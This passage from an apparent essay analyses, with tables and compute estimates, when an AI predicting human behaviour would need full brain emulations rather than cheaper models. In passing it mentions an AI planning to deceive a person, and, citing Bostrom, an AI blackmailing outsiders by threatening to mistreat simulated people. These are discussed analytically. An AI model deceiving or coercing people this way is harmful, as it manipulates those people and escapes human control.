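With w = 10^8 and ρ = 0.9, this comes to about 20,600. A compute ratio of 10^8 is realistic for comparing an emulation with a language model, because a level 5 emulation with full dendrites in the cortex needs 10^8 to 10^9 times as much computation as a 70-billion-parameter model generating ten tokens per second.

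The next table shows how many detailed runs it takes to estimate an acceptance rate near 50% to within one percentage point, with w still at 10^8. Using the emulation alone would take 2,500 runs.

| Correlation between the models | Cheap runs per detailed run | Detailed runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,800 | 1,875 |
| 0.9 | 20,600 | 475 |
| 0.99 | 70,200 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 223,000 | 5 |

At a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one run in 20,000 is an emulation, but those runs take about 99.98% of the computation. Using the simpler model reduces the total computation about fivefold. A better simple model reduces the number of emulations further, but never to zero, because the method needs some detailed runs to remove the bias. If an efficient predictor would work like Peherstorfer and colleagues' method, it would still run occasional emulations.

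A correlation of 0.9 may be too optimistic for individual choices, because part of each choice is random. For the person who accepts 90% of requests when rested and 40% when tired, a low-compute model that gave these probabilities exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.52 with single runs of a perfect emulation. Combining the two would reduce the number of emulation runs by little more than a quarter. In this example, though, no model could predict the choices better than the low-compute one, so the predictor would not need the emulation.

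Other methods use the detailed model only in selected cases. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe one called filtering, in which a program runs a simpler model first and turns to the detailed one only if the simpler model's result looks unreliable or especially interesting. Bostrom similarly imagines the creators of a simulated world saving computation by filling in microscopic detail only when someone inside the simulation is about to look through a microscope. A predictor could likewise use a language model for ordinary days and an emulation when a person faces an unfamiliar decision.

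### Could a predictor do without detailed runs?

Multifidelity Monte Carlo guarantees only that the combined estimate agrees, on average, with the detailed model. If the emulation is wrong about the person, the combined estimate will have the same error on average. Peherstorfer and colleagues define the high-fidelity model as one that is accurate enough for the task. Nobody has shown that an emulation would predict people well enough to meet that definition, or that a model that needs less compute could not.

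Even a planner with a perfect emulation might accept some bias to save computation. At a correlation of 0.9 and an acceptance rate near 50%, the combined method has a smaller typical error than the low-compute model alone only if that model's bias is larger than the figure in the right-hand column.

| Total budget, in detailed runs | Bias at which emulation starts to help |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 percentage points |
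| 100 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.22 percentage points |

The first row is only a theoretical limit, since one detailed run would not be enough to estimate the correlation. Still, a predictor that can run only a handful of emulations should usually ignore them and rely on any model that needs little compute and is accurate to within a few percentage points.

The predictor may not know how biased the simpler model is. Peherstorfer and colleagues give this as the main reason for keeping the detailed model. Replacing the detailed model entirely saves the most computation but leaves an error whose size is typically unknown.

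When the goal is to predict people, the predictor could also measure that error by comparing the cheap model's output with what people actually do. Peherstorfer and colleagues mention that many of these methods could potentially use experimental and historical data alongside models. Real people could then replace the emulation in the formula, so the predictor would observe a few hundred of them and run the cheap model millions of times. Asking someone a question usually costs far less than the $370 of electricity for a minute of level 5 emulation, and the answer contains no modelling error. Park and colleagues checked their simulations this way.

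A predictor could also use emulations to train a surrogate model, then rely on the surrogate alone once it was accurate enough. But training it might take many emulations. A million one-minute runs at level 5 would take 6 × 10^28 operations, or almost two years on a machine with 10^21 FLOP/s. If the emulated people had any experiences, the runs would also add up to almost two years of subjective time.

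These alternatives work less well in new situations. A surrogate or a language model can fail when conditions differ from its training data, as digital twins did when Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects. Past observations of people have the same limit, since nobody has seen how people behave in a kind of disaster that has never happened. An AI that wanted to deceive someone also couldn't ask that person whether the plan would work. An emulation reproduces the causes of behaviour, so it might keep working where patterns from past behaviour do not. However, detailed neuron models have also failed outside the conditions they were built for, so a predictor would need evidence that its emulation was more reliable in new situations than models that need less compute.

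An AI can't question people who are dead, in hiding or far away. But it usually couldn't scan their brains either, and emulating a particular person requires a scan. The argument for emulation is stronger if the person's brain was scanned before death, or if the AI needs only a typical human and already has scans of other people.

Abundant computing power is a more general reason to expect some detailed runs. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that a civilisation that spread as far as it could through space could perform at least 10^85 operations. That is enough for 10^58 emulated lives of 100 years each at about 10^18 operations per simulated second, or about 3 × 10^53 at the roadmap's figure for level 5. A one-minute level 5 run would use less than a billionth of a billionth of the work a single planet-sized computer could do in one second, so even a minor decision might justify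 an emulation.

Even when computing is plentiful, a more detailed model is worth running only if it brings some benefit. Once a model's errors are well below the person's own randomness, more detail barely changes any decision, and the predictor would have other uses for the computing power. The case for detailed runs is therefore strongest when computing is so abundant that its other uses are worth almost nothing, and when the detailed model is known to correct a real error in the simpler one.

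A predictor that didn't know whether detail helped would also have reason to run a few emulations to find out. If a thousand runs showed that level 5 predicted real people no better than level 4, the AI could use level 4 from then on. A large improvement might affect billions of later predictions. The experiment could be worth running even if the AI expected to find no improvement, which the comparison by Billeh and colleagues in the mouse visual cortex suggests is possible. The AI would need real people to compare the results with, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is right.

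### Emulations for other purposes

An AI might also run emulations for reasons other than prediction. *Superintelligence 12* lists blackmail, in which the AI threatens to mistreat simulated people unless someone outside gives in, and making outsiders unsure whether they are in a simulation. Bostrom considers that later civilisations might simulate their ancestors for scientific interest or entertainment. For these purposes, a model that only predicted the right behaviour might not be enough. Blackmail, for instance, works only if the person being blackmailed believes that the simulated people can suffer.

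Bostrom also gives reasons why advanced civilisations might run few or no such simulations. They might ban the simulations because of the suffering inside them, though the ban would have to work everywhere. They might also learn nothing useful from them, or find easier ways to enjoy themselves.

Even someone who wanted to simulate conscious people could simulate the rest of the population in less detail. Bostrom describes "shadow-people", simulated only well enough that the fully simulated people would notice nothing odd. In 2003 he thought it was unclear how much computation this would save. Language models now give a rough indication for written conversation. One with 70 billion parameters needs about 7,000 times less computation than an efficient level 4 emulation.
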